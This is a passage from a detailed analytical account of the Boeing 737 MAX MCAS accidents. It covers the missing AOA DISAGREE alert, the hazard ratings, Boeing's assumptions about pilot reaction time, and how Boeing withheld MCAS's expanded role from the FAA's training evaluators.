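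Boeing's AOA DISAGREE alert was meant for this kind of fault. It was supposed to appear on both pilots' displays when the left and right angle-of-attack readings differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 continuous seconds in flight. Boeing introduced it on the NG in 2006 after customers asked for it, fitted it to every NG built from then on, and specified it as standard on the MAX.

The MAX's display software did not follow that specification. It tied the alert to the angle-of-attack indicator, an optional dial that shows pilots the angle, so the alert worked only for airlines that had chosen the dial. About 20 per cent had, but Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines had not.

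Boeing found the error in 2017, within several months of the first MAX deliveries. According to EAIB, the company decided that the missing alert did not affect safety or certification, and postponed the correction until a display software upgrade scheduled for the third quarter of 2020. Meanwhile, it kept delivering aircraft without the alert. Boeing informed the FAA and the airlines only after the Lion Air crash, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure criticised its lack of transparency.

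Boeing argued in its defence that the AOA DISAGREE alert supplied only supplementary information. Pilots fly by airspeed, attitude, altitude and engine thrust, and they have the stick shaker to warn of a stall. The alert's procedure partly supports this argument, because it listed airspeed and altitude errors that might follow but gave pilots no action to take.

On Ethiopian 302, a working alert would have appeared at about 05:38:55, roughly 65 seconds before MCAS first moved the stabilizer. It would have shown the crew that the two vanes disagreed. To act on it, the pilots would also have needed to know that one bad vane could set off repeated nose-down trim and how to respond, and the AOA DISAGREE procedure did not explain either.

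The alert might have helped more on the ground in Indonesia. The replacement sensor's bias was twice the alert's threshold, so the message should have appeared on the first flight after the repair, the evening before the crash. KNKT describes separate fault-finding procedures for airspeed, altitude and angle-of-attack disagreements. Pilots can report only the messages they see, and engineers have several possible causes to check when pilots report an airspeed or altitude disagreement. A report of AOA DISAGREE would have directed them to the sensors.

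Boeing's view of the alert was also easier to defend for the NG, where the requirement originated. A vane disagreement on the NG could produce false warnings and wrong speeds, but the plane had no MCAS for it to activate. The alert mattered more on the MAX because the same disagreement could move the stabilizer, yet its specification had not changed.

### Other systems that compared the two sides

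Several systems on the MAX routinely compared left and right data. The display computers received data from both ADIRUs, so they could generate the disagreement messages. The flight directors had a comparator that removed the pitch bars when the two sides' guidance differed too much near the ground. The flight management computer, which sends thrust targets to the automatic throttle, also compared the two sides.

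During the Ethiopian flight, the flight management computer detected a large difference between the left and right true airspeeds and stopped sending valid thrust commands. At around the same time, the flight control computer was still moving the stabilizer based on readings from the vane that had caused the difference.

Shutting off a function also creates problems. When the thrust commands were lost, the crew received no explicit alert. The display only showed "ARM" where it would normally have shown "N1", the automatic throttle's thrust mode. The engines stayed close to takeoff power, and the aircraft accelerated. When a comparison switches off a function to keep out bad data, the crew also needs to be told what has been switched off.

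Boeing had also built an earlier MCAS for the KC-46, a US Air Force tanker based on the 767. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure compares the military and commercial versions in its report, and accounts published after the crashes describe the tanker's version as using more than one sensor. If these accounts are right, Boeing had already built an MCAS that did not depend on a single vane, although it could not have copied the design directly to the MAX because the tanker is a different aircraft with different computers.

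When the readings from two vanes disagree, it is clear that one is wrong, but not which one. If MCAS had compared the two, it would have had to shut down whenever they disagreed, as the redesigned version does. That would have been acceptable, because the MAX can fly safely without MCAS. Boeing chose to rely on one vane based on how dangerous it judged a false activation to be, and that judgement depended on how quickly it expected pilots to respond.

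## The pilot as the safeguard: the means of stopping MCAS and the assumption that they would be used

A pilot could oppose MCAS by pulling the control column, pressing the electric trim switches, cutting the power to the trim motor, or turning the trim wheel by hand. A crew could fly to its destination and land if it trimmed the aircraft back with the switches, then cut the power and used the wheel, as one crew did. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that ordinary crews would respond correctly within a few seconds.

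### Pulling the column

When the nose drops, pilots pull back on the control column, and on earlier 737s doing so also stopped the trim motor. According to KNKT, moving the column away from neutral operated cutout switches that blocked any electric trim opposing the elevator. With the column held back, the motor couldn't trim nose-down, whether the automation or a pilot commanded it. A pilot could therefore stop many kinds of trim fault without working out what had gone wrong.

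Pulling back on the control column normally stopped automatic nose-down trim, but MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling. Boeing therefore modified the switching module on the first officer's side so that pulling the column did not stop the trim while MCAS was active. The protection returned as soon as MCAS stopped. Pulling the column still stopped other automatic nose-down trim on the MAX, so what pilots had learned on older 737s remained true except when MCAS was active.

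The column still moved the elevator, so pilots could hold the nose up for a time by pulling back. The force needed grew with each degree of nose-down trim they left uncorrected, and the elevator feel shift could increase it further. Pulling back no longer held the nose up once the stabilizer had moved further than the elevator could balance.

US rules let a manufacturer count on pilots using the control column to counter a failure of an automatic control system. Section 25.672 of the federal airworthiness standards requires that pilots be able to make an "initial counteraction" to such a failure without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching the system off or by moving the flight controls in the normal way. Using the column to move the elevator probably met that standard for one MCAS activation, but not for a series of activations that the pilots did not trim out.

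### The electric trim switches

The thumb switches were the best of the four controls because they stopped MCAS, reversed what it had done, and took no strength to use. JATR found that Boeing treated them as the primary means of stopping a stabilizer runaway in both its assumptions and its validation tests.

Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches, but each use re-armed it, so a crew had to keep trimming for as long as the angle-of-attack vane read high. According to the NTSB, the crew of Lion Air 610 responded to each activation with nose-up trim but did not fully reverse the last few.

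Fully reversing an activation is hard because pilots normally trim by feel, holding the switch until the force on the column disappears, and a shaking column with abnormal forces on it is a poor guide. Reversing the latest activation may also leave part of an earlier one in place. On Ethiopian 302, the captain only partly countered the first activation, so the aircraft was still out of trim after he fully countered the second.

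### The cutout switches

The two cutout switches sit side by side on the centre pedestal, just behind the thrust levers. Moving either one to CUTOUT removed power from the trim motor, so MCAS could no longer trim the aircraft. Extending the flaps or engaging the autopilot would also have kept MCAS from acting, but a crew that didn't know when it operated had no reason to try either for that purpose.

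Stopping MCAS with the two cutout switches also disabled the thumb switches that pilots used for electric trim. No setting stopped only MCAS, so a crew that restored power to the thumb switches also restored MCAS.

Cutting the power also left the stabilizer where it was, so the order of actions mattered. A crew that trimmed first had a balanced aircraft and needed the wheel only for small adjustments, but cutting the power first left the aircraft still pitching down and removed the quickest way to correct it.

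JATR thought the second case could be hazardous or even catastrophic, depending on how far out of trim the aircraft was. It recommended that the FAA check whether the runaway procedure emphasized using electric trim before the cutout switches strongly enough, and that it allow for crews who use the cutout switches first. That mistake is easy to make because cutting the power is an obvious response to a motor running when it shouldn't be.

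### The manual trim wheel

Pilots can turn a trim wheel on either side of the pedestal to move the stabilizer by cable when the motor has no power. The wheel needs no computer and works well when the aircraft is close to trim, but the air can push on the stabilizer too hard for a pilot to turn the wheel.

The stabilizer pivots near its rear, and a jackscrew raises or lowers its front edge. MCAS pushes the aircraft's nose down by raising the front edge. To hold the nose up, the pilot pulls the column, which tilts the elevator up so that the air presses the tail down. Much of this pressure falls behind the pivot, so it tends to lift the front edge further in the direction MCAS moved it. To correct the trim, the pilot turning the trim wheel has to pull the front edge down against that load, which also presses the jackscrew's threads together and adds friction.

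The load increases with elevator deflection and with dynamic pressure. The further out of trim the stabilizer is, the more the pilot has to deflect the elevator. For the same deflection, the load at 340 knots is about 1.8 times the load at 250 knots. An aircraft that is badly out of trim nose-down tends to accelerate, so the deflection and the dynamic pressure can increase together.

Releasing the column would take the elevator's load off the stabilizer and make the wheel easier to turn, but the nose would then drop. A crew with plenty of height can ease off, turn the wheel, pull up and repeat, but the maneuver loses too much height to use close to the ground.

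JATR found that the force needed to turn the trim wheel could become significant if pilots took longer to react than Boeing assumed, especially at high speed. Boeing's engineering simulator would not have shown this, because its trim wheel had no load on it and so turned far too easily. Pilots were also unlikely to have learned it in training. The MAX syllabus included a trim runaway in the simulator, but did not specifically cover how airspeed affects the force on the wheel, or how to recognise and correct an aircraft badly out of trim.

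### A checklist for a different fault

Boeing expected crews to respond to unwanted trim with the runaway stabilizer checklist, which 737 pilots memorize. In the NTSB's summary, the pilots hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle if they are on, move the cutout switches to CUTOUT, and trim by hand. Completing these steps would have stopped MCAS, even if the crew had never heard of it.

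To begin the runaway stabilizer checklist, the pilots had to recognise a runaway, which the checklist describes as continuous, uncommanded stabilizer movement. In the classic case, a motor or relay sticks and the trim wheel keeps spinning. In a false MCAS activation, the wheel turned for up to about nine seconds and stopped by itself. If a pilot pressed the thumb switch, the stabilizer moved in the commanded direction and then stayed still for five seconds, which gave the pilot some reason to think the trim was working.

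Pilots were also used to seeing the Speed Trim System turn the trim wheel, and the other alarms pointed to other checklists. The crew that landed safely the evening before the Lion Air crash worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer.

Boeing's assessment depended on pilots connecting the trouble with the trim almost immediately. Boeing was right that pilots could make the connection, since two of the three crews who faced the fault eventually used the cutout switches. But the crew on the earlier Lion Air flight used them only after several MCAS activations, and the Ethiopian crew used them after two, with the stabilizer still out of trim.

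### Severity classes and the single-failure rule

To certify a critical system, a manufacturer first carries out a functional hazard assessment. For each function, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly, and rate how severe the result would be. The rating determines how unlikely the failure has to be, and so how much protection the design needs.

The table gives the four classes in common use, with the effects as KNKT describes them. The last column is a calculation of the average time between failures in an imaginary fleet of 300 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, if a failure occurs at the highest rate its class permits.

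| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest permitted probability per flight hour | Average interval in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 10 hours |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 | 6 weeks |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, or a crew too burdened to perform tasks accurately or completely | 1 in 10 million | 11 years |
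| Catastrophic | The aircraft cannot continue safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion | 1,100 years |

The numbers differ between documents because the FAA's older 1988 circular has only three classes. KNKT gives that version's limit for a major failure as one in ten million. Boeing used the four-class version, in which a "major" failure may have what the NTSB calls a "remote" probability, up to one in 100,000.

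A second requirement, from the FAA's fail-safe design concept, is that no single failure may have a catastrophic result, however unlikely that failure is. The design therefore has to tolerate the failure of even a very reliable part, usually by including a second part or limiting the damage the failure can do.

### How "major" let one vane through

Boeing rated the loss of MCAS as minor, which is reasonable because the aircraft can fly safely without it. Boeing rated two hazards from unintended MCAS operation in the normal flight envelope (the speeds and manoeuvres that airlines ordinarily use) as major. One was MCAS running to the limit of its authority, as it did in the accidents.

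Because Boeing rated the event major, MCAS could rely on a single vane as long as false readings were limited to about one in 100,000 hours, which a well-made sensor can plausibly achieve. A hazardous rating would have made the limit 100 times stricter, and a single sensor exposed to birds, ice, ground equipment and repair errors would have had little chance of meeting it. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out relying on a single vane, however reliable it was.

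Boeing rated MCAS failures as hazardous in more extreme flying, outside the normal envelope. According to JATR, Boeing met that rating's limit of one in ten million by multiplying the chance of the failure by the chance of the aircraft being in that condition, which it took as one in 1,000. By that arithmetic, the failure could happen as often as once in 10,000 hours, a looser requirement than the one for a major hazard. JATR noted that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and that manufacturers did not normally use it this way.

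In a 2019 presentation to the NTSB, Boeing gave three reasons for the "major" rating. Pilots would readily notice unintended trim from the turning trim wheel, the changing flight path or the heavier column. They could return to level flight with the column alone or with the stabilizer trim. And if the nose-down trim was continuous, they would recognise a runaway and follow the procedure for it.

All three are about what pilots would do, and none limits what MCAS could do if they responded differently. The definitions in the table make them a weak basis for the rating. A failure is hazardous if the crew can't be relied on to perform tasks accurately or completely. A crew with a shaking column, conflicting speeds, several warnings and repeated nose-down trim fits that definition, even before anyone loses control.

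### The three-second assumption

Boeing's assessment rested on four assumptions about pilots, which the company told the NTSB it used for flight controls on all its models:

- Pilots readily recognise an unintended control input and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to reduce heavy control forces, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight condition.
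- Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have memorised.

An "immediate" response meant one within about four seconds. FAA guidance for test flights often allows a pilot one second to recognise a fault and three more to react, and JATR found that manufacturers seemed to use this timing as a design assumption. In four seconds, MCAS would add a little over one degree of unwanted trim, which Boeing expected a pilot to manage without trouble.

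Under the guidance, test pilots, who know which fault is coming, were to wait before recovering so that the test would not be too easy. The guidance was never a forecast of how fast airline pilots respond. JATR traced the three seconds to a 1968 document on autopilots, from a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly because they did not fully trust it. The panel looked for studies supporting the figures and found none.

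The studies it did find suggest that pilots respond more slowly than the guidance assumes. In FAA research, private pilots took many seconds, and in some cases many minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even with events they were expecting. Manufacturers had little reason to look into this, because the rules required them to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

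On the Ethiopian flight, the captain first pressed the trim switch about 12 seconds after MCAS started, according to the NTSB's figures. That was three times as long as Boeing had assumed, and the first activation had already ended.

Section 25.255 of the certification rules requires a manufacturer to show that an aircraft still handles acceptably when it is out of trim. Boeing showed this for 0.6 units of nose-down trim, the amount the pilot's own switches produce in the same three seconds with the flaps up. MCAS moves the trim 0.81 units in three seconds and 2.5 units in a full command, about four times what Boeing demonstrated.

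### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested its assumptions with pilots in an engineering simulator. The engineers moved the stabilizer at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have, up to MCAS's maximum authority. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose go down. They responded as expected, and the rating of "major" did not change.

The engineers did not simulate the fault that would set MCAS off, so the column did not shake and no speed or altitude warnings appeared in the tests. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests were about how pilots respond to unintended MCAS operation, whatever its cause. The safety assessment of the trim system also left out the shaking and the warnings. A trim wheel that turns unexpectedly is easy to notice when nothing else is wrong in the cockpit, but in the accidents it started turning after the crew had been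 dealing with other alarms for a minute or more.

Boeing did not assess repeated activation as a separate danger, because it expected crews to trim out each activation completely. JATR recommended that manufacturers also test what happens when pilots don't do what the designers assume, for example when they fail to trim out the fault.

JATR also observed that Boeing often relied on its test pilots, including its chief pilot, to validate important design decisions, and that these pilots are not representative of airline pilots. The panel criticised the assumption that MAX pilots would be experienced NG pilots. Some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer of Ethiopian 302 had come directly to the MAX as a new pilot.

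The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure drew attention to a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. In the version Boeing delivered, MCAS could complete a full command within 10 seconds. Whether the pilot was slow or was deliberately testing a late response, Boeing had evidence that the severity of the failure depended on a few seconds of human reaction time.

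A rough calculation shows how reliably crews had to respond. Suppose that MCAS activates falsely once in 100,000 flight hours, the most that a major rating permits, and that a crew that responds too late crashes. To keep these crashes below one in a billion flight hours, no more than one crew in 10,000 may respond too late. Even then, the single-failure rule would forbid the design. Three crews faced the fault in service, and two of them crashed. The sample is very small, but two crashes in three are hard to reconcile with a failure rate of one in 10,000.

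A 2002 joint study by the FAA and industry, cited by the NTSB, warned that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, so Boeing could not have looked up the true rate. The NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019, but certification did not require them.

### The failure nobody re-examined

A separate Boeing study, the single and multiple failure analysis, should have traced a false angle-of-attack reading through every system it affected. JATR found that Boeing had analysed only the worst case for these sensors, in which the aircraft loses the reading on one side and gets a false one on the other. Boeing had already rated this combination as catastrophic before MCAS existed, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS.

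Looking only at the worst case hid how much MCAS had changed the effects of a single false reading. The double failure already had the worst possible rating, so MCAS could not raise it, but the rating for a single false reading could still get worse.

Before MCAS, a single false reading was a nuisance that crews could handle. KNKT lists 27 reported events on Boeing 737s between 2001 and 2018 in which the stick shaker went off during or shortly after takeoff. Crews returned to the airport in 18 of them, diverted in three and continued to their destination in five, including the Lion Air flight on the evening before the crash. The outcome of the remaining event is unknown. Boeing's assumptions about how crews would handle a false reading came from earlier programmes, and this record helps explain why they seemed safe. But JATR found that Boeing had not formally validated them for an aircraft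 on which the same reading could also move the stabilizer.

### Whether Boeing revisited the assessment in 2016

The NTSB and JATR appear to disagree about what Boeing did after it expanded MCAS's authority in March 2016. According to the NTSB, pilots evaluated the revised function in a motion simulator, and Boeing concluded that the hazard rating had not changed. JATR found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C, which had only the high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D and certified the aircraft with Revision E.

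Both accounts can be true, because Boeing seems to have had pilots recheck the hazard rating without redoing the written system safety assessment. According to JATR, the company considered high speed the critical case and so saw no need to revise the assessment for low speeds.

The reaction-time assumption also made the expansion look less important than it was. MCAS would have reached its original limit in just over two seconds and stopped, which protected the aircraft even if the pilot did nothing. With the new limit, the aircraft depended on the pilot reacting quickly. MCAS would apply about 1.1 degrees of trim if the pilot reacted in four seconds, and the full 2.5 if the pilot took ten. In an analysis that assumed a four-second response, MCAS would never reach the new limit.

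### The reviews and the reply

In September 2019, the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. The crews of all three flights, the two that crashed and the one that landed safely, responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. Robert Sumwalt, then the board's chairman, said the crews in the two accidents did not respond to several simultaneous alarms as Boeing and the FAA had expected.

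The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to redo the MAX assessments, taking into account every alert that could accompany a failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It wanted the same for other US airliners, and for the FAA to warn foreign regulators. It also called for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that help a crew find the most urgent problem among several alerts. The board compared the accidents with the crash of Air France 447, an Airbus lost in the Atlantic in 2009 after a series of failure messages did not help its crew identify blocked airspeed probes.

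JATR reported the following month that Boeing had made pilot action a primary protection against MCAS hazards before considering other options, contrary to Boeing's own instructions for safe design. Safety engineers normally try to remove a hazard first, then to contain it or warn of it, and only then rely on procedures and training. The panel also had the impression that Boeing used its hazard assessments to document a finished design rather than to shape it.

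According to Koenig and Krisher in *Safety board*, Boeing held that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. The procedure existed, and it worked for one crew, but only after several MCAS activations. The board criticized Boeing's expectation that every crew would respond quickly and reliably, and one crew's success doesn't show that they would.

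Boeing and the FAA also suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system was flawed. JATR's chairman, Christopher Hart, wrote more mildly in his covering letter that compliance with every rule does not necessarily ensure safety when systems are complex.

Compliance is a fairly strong defence of the four assumptions. The NTSB found them consistent with the regulations and with FAA guidance, in which the agency told manufacturers to assume that pilots would trim away heavy forces at once. JATR blamed the FAA for part of this, since the agency had left recommendations for updating its safety-assessment rules unadopted since 2001, and the panel called the resulting guidance "geriatric".

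The claim is weaker for the assessment as a whole. The NTSB pointed out that manufacturers may assume that pilots will respond correctly partly because they must also show that their controls and warnings minimise crew errors. Boeing had not examined the warnings that a false vane reading would produce. It also did not identify MCAS as subject to section 25.1302, which requires that trained crews can use cockpit equipment safely, so nobody designed human-factors tests for MCAS. JATR found the safety documents so fragmented that it was hard to tell whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance.

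The FAA's later review covered more than pilot response. Its preliminary summary (FAA, 2021) listed the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor as the first safety issue. JATR had recommended more broadly that the FAA re-examine every hazard rated major whose main protection is crew action, to see whether it could be catastrophic.

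## What pilots and regulators were told about MCAS

Boeing relied on pilots to stop a false MCAS activation, but did not describe the system in its manuals or training materials. The FAA officials who decided how to train those pilots knew only of an early version that worked at high speed. The FAA engineers who certified the flight controls knew that Boeing had extended MCAS to low speed, but Boeing's paperwork gave them a poor idea of how it worked.

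### The training target

Before a US airline can fly a new model, the FAA must decide whether the aircraft meets airworthiness standards and how much training its pilots need. The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG) makes the training decision. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), the AEG had separate staff and reporting lines from the people who judged airworthiness. Boeing divided the work in the same way, with its technical pilots supplying information to the AEG and another group dealing with certification. The agreement suspended a criminal charge against Boeing and included a detailed statement of facts, which the company admitted, about its dealings with the AEG.

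When a manufacturer updates an existing aircraft, the AEG compares the new version with the old one and sets a level of "differences training" from A to E. Level A can mean reading highlighted pages of a manual. Level B is generally a computer course with a test at the end, and Level D generally includes time in a full-flight simulator. The AEG publishes its decision in a Flight Standardization Board report, which also contains information that the manufacturer must put into US airlines' manuals and training materials.

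Boeing wanted the MAX to require no more than Level B training. An NG pilot could finish a Level B course in a few hours on a tablet, anywhere. For Level D, the pilot would have to travel to a simulator and spend time away from flying passengers, and the airline might have to buy simulators costing millions of dollars each. Boeing estimated that implementing simulator training for the MAX would cost $243.6 million. It had also reportedly promised Southwest Airlines a discount on each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

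Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer until March 2017, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in a 2020 interview that Level B differences training had been a design objective. In May 2013 he sent senior colleagues a list of 14 open risks and trade-offs, including keeping that training to 16 hours or less. One of his concerns was an autopilot change that adding MCAS had made necessary.

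In November 2014 one of Boeing's technical pilots wrote to their chief, Mark Forkner, that nothing could jeopardise Level B. A month later Forkner wrote that if Boeing lost it, he would be blamed for costing the company tens of millions of dollars.

### The light and the name

In November 2012, a Boeing design memo showed a mock-up of a warning light that would come on if MCAS failed to activate. Boeing later dropped the light. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, told Congress that the existing failure light for the Speed Trim System already covered such a failure.

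The MCAS light would have stayed dark on both accident flights, because it was for failures to activate, and MCAS was activating when it shouldn't have. The light might still have helped indirectly, because the manual would have had to explain it, and pilots would at least have learned that the system existed.

An internal email from May 2014 shows Boeing's staff were still discussing how to tell crews about an MCAS failure. They rated the failure as minor if the crew got a warning and major if it did not. They also asked what a crew would do with the warning. The discussion was about losing MCAS, which the aircraft can safely fly without, so the question was reasonable. But a crew facing a false activation had far more use for the information.

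In May 2013, a Boeing team discussed what to call the system. An entry in the company's tracking database said that "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", because manuals and training would have to change. It recommended looking into dropping the name MCAS and covering the function under "revised speed trim". Minutes circulated that June warned that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". The team decided to use the name only inside Boeing and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim.

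The team checked this plan with an authorized representative, a Boeing employee whom the FAA allows to do certification work on its behalf, and the representative agreed to it. Authorized representatives are meant to look after the public interest for the FAA from inside the company, but this one approved wording that Boeing had chosen partly to limit the FAA's scrutiny.

Boeing disputes this reading. In a 2020 letter to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it wrote that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS, using that name and describing it as new. It added that the 2013 team had recommended keeping the name. The committee's staff accept that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators, that the description was technically accurate, and that no senior official attended the meeting. But they object that the manager seems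 to have accepted the whole recommendation, including what to say externally.

The minutes are good evidence of motive but weaker evidence that the wording affected the FAA's review. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing's early briefings presented MCAS as a modification to Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions, and that the FAA's engineers therefore did not examine it closely. The 2013 team wanted that outcome, but the limited conditions may have mattered as much as the name, since MCAS really was a function for high-speed turns in 2013.

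### The request to remove MCAS from the manual

In June 2015, Forkner and other Boeing employees told the AEG that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn. This was correct at the time but became wrong the following year, when Boeing extended the system's speed range from about Mach 0.6–0.8 down to Mach 0.2, which includes the speeds flown around takeoff and landing.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that two senior managers, Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, approved the redesign at 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016. At 11:16 that morning, Forkner emailed an AEG official asking permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. Boeing argued that MCAS operated only far outside the normal operating envelope. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed.

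The timing may well be a coincidence. The committee could not determine whether Forkner knew of the redesign when he wrote. His later messages suggest that he did not, and the conspiracy to which Boeing admitted begins only in November 2016. If he didn't know, the March request was an honest mistake that happened because Boeing's engineers could redesign a flight control without telling the people who described it to the training authority. Either way, the FAA agreed to the omission based on a description that had been out of date for about three hours.

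In August 2016, the AEG gave the MAX a provisional Level B, assuming no significant changes to the aircraft's systems. Forkner told colleagues that the programme's management was very happy. On 10 November, in an email about a possible change to another part of the flight controls, he warned that telling the regulators about a new difference would be "a huge threat" to the Level B decision. He added that the programme had directed his team not to create any differences.

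### The messages of November 2016

Five days after that email, Forkner was flying a MAX simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. He messaged a colleague that the system was now active down to Mach 0.2 and was "running rampant in the sim on me", adding that this was at least what a simulator engineer thought was happening. He then wrote, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because no one had told them.

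This exchange became the most quoted evidence in the case, though people who quote it often leave out the word in brackets. The full exchange suggests that Forkner had believed what he told the AEG in 2015 and had just discovered that it was no longer true. His colleague first replied that they would have to update the manual's description of Speed Trim, so both men seem to have seen at once that the change affected what they had written for pilots.

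The criminal case depended on what they did next. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's agreement, a senior engineer confirmed to Forkner around this time that MCAS could activate outside high-speed turns. When an AEG employee asked Forkner about the simulator session, he did not mention the change. On 17 November the AEG sent Boeing a draft of its report on the MAX. Boeing returned it five days later and proposed deleting a reference to MCAS, saying both sides had agreed to leave it out because it was outside the normal operating envelope. In January 2017 Forkner reminded the AEG to delete MCAS, giving the same reason.

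The AEG's report, published on 5 July 2017, set pilot training at Level B and did not mention MCAS. Boeing's technical pilots had already been sending airlines drafts of the report, the manuals and the training materials, none of which mentioned the system. Boeing later admitted that Forkner and his colleague had intentionally withheld the information. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud.

### Three audiences

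The table compares what each group had heard from Boeing by the time of the first crash.

| Audience | Its task | What Boeing had told it | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line pilots | Recognise and stop a false activation | Nothing about MCAS in manuals or training | Any knowledge of the system |
| The FAA's AEG | Set pilot training and the contents of its report | MCAS exists and works only in high-speed wind-up turns | The extension to low speed |
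| FAA certification engineers | Decide whether the aircraft met airworthiness standards | MCAS exists and also works at low speed | A clear account of its sensor inputs, design and limits |

The FAA therefore knew about the expansion, but the AEG, its group that set training, did not. Boeing bears most of the blame, since its technical pilots were responsible for keeping the AEG up to date. But the FAA was organised in a way that allowed its engineers to know that a flight control had changed while its training officials kept working from the old description. JATR found that Boeing had delivered information about MCAS in fragments to disconnected groups, which made the system's implications hard to recognise.

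The certification engineers also lacked full information about MCAS. JATR concluded that Boeing's certification documents would not have made them aware of the system's architecture, signal inputs or limits of authority. In a draft review after the Lion Air crash, the FAA found that an independent reviewer could not have understood the full system from the safety assessment alone. These findings are consistent with Boeing's claim that it disclosed the expansion, because an engineer could know that MCAS now worked at Mach 0.2 without knowing that one faulty vane could activate it repeatedly.

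In a Boeing simulator test, a pilot's slow response proved catastrophic. Boeing's engineers cited the result in six updates of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, but according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing never shared it with the FAA or pilots because no specific rule required it to. The result would have been especially useful to the FAA engineers evaluating MCAS, because the system's "major" rating depended on pilots reacting quickly.

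Some people inside Boeing didn't understand the system either. In December 2015, an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. When an adviser to the representatives asked in June 2016 what MCAS would do with a faulty reading, a colleague incorrectly answered that it would shut down immediately. The same week, an engineer asked whether a test pilot's trouble with repeated activations was a safety or certification issue. A colleague didn't think it was a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up badly out of trim.

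That exception describes both crashes fairly accurately. Knowledge of MCAS was scattered within Boeing, which complicates the idea that the company knew of the danger and concealed it. One engineer had seen how repeated activations could build up, another wrongly believed that bad sensor data would switch MCAS off, and the technical pilots still thought it worked only at high speed. Boeing concealed information about the system's speed range from the AEG, but nothing in the agreement suggests that Forkner or his colleague knew that a single vane could trigger MCAS repeatedly.

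### The case for leaving MCAS out

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, defended the omission before Congress in October 2019. He said that Boeing intended to give pilots the material they needed to fly the aircraft, not to educate them on the details of its systems, and that too much information can make a manual worse.

There is a serious argument for not telling pilots about MCAS. An airliner has far more automatic functions than a pilot can usefully remember, and in an emergency a pilot needs to recognise a symptom and carry out a few steps. Boeing's runaway stabilizer checklist worked for unwanted trim from any source, so a crew did not have to decide which component had failed. A pilot who stops to diagnose the software may lose time. MCAS was also for a manoeuvre that airline pilots never fly, so most of them would never see it work.

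The last point concerns how often MCAS would be needed, but pilots needed to know about false activations, which depended on sensor faults and not on wind-up turns. Boeing's hazard rating allowed a false activation about once every six weeks in a fleet of 300 busy aircraft. That was the maximum allowed rate and not a forecast, but it is hard to reconcile with telling pilots nothing because the system would almost never act. The argument was better for the original design, which would not have activated in an ordinary climb on a false vane reading alone.

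KNKT's finding weakens the rest of the argument, because a checklist that works for any cause is useful only if pilots recognise the symptom. The Indonesian agency wrote that a crew who did not know about MCAS might mistake its activation for the Speed Trim System, although MCAS moves the stabilizer faster. With the flaps up, MCAS moved it about three times as fast as normal automatic trim. The speed of the trim wheel would have seemed only a bit odd to a pilot who had not read about MCAS, but one who had read a paragraph about it could have used that speed as a clue.

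Boeing also did not tell pilots that pulling back on the column would not stop MCAS. Differences training exists to cover such changes in how a primary control behaves, and no checklist could convey this one to a pilot who believed that pulling back would still work.

KNKT concluded that omitting MCAS from the manual made the problem harder to diagnose, and the evidence supports this. The evidence does not show that a manual entry would have saved Lion Air 610. The crew who flew the same aircraft the evening before knew nothing of MCAS and landed safely, and the Ethiopian crew crashed after Boeing had sent airlines notices about the fault. Adding a sentence or two to the manual would have cost Boeing very little, unless it led the AEG to ask for more training.

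In January 2019, three months after the first crash, Boeing told the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG) that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manuals remained valid, and that the system did not affect the knowledge or skills pilots needed. In October, John Hamilton, chief engineer of Boeing's commercial airplanes division, told Congress that pilots did want more information and that Boeing would add it to the manuals. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found it difficult to tell whether Boeing had removed MCAS from the manuals to deceive or through poor judgement.

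### What Boeing admitted and what a jury decided

In January 2021, the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing the work of the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group on the MAX. The charge did not cover MCAS's reliance on one angle-of-attack vane, its hazard rating or the deaths in the crashes. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the department would delay prosecution for three years while Boeing improved its compliance programme and reported on its progress.

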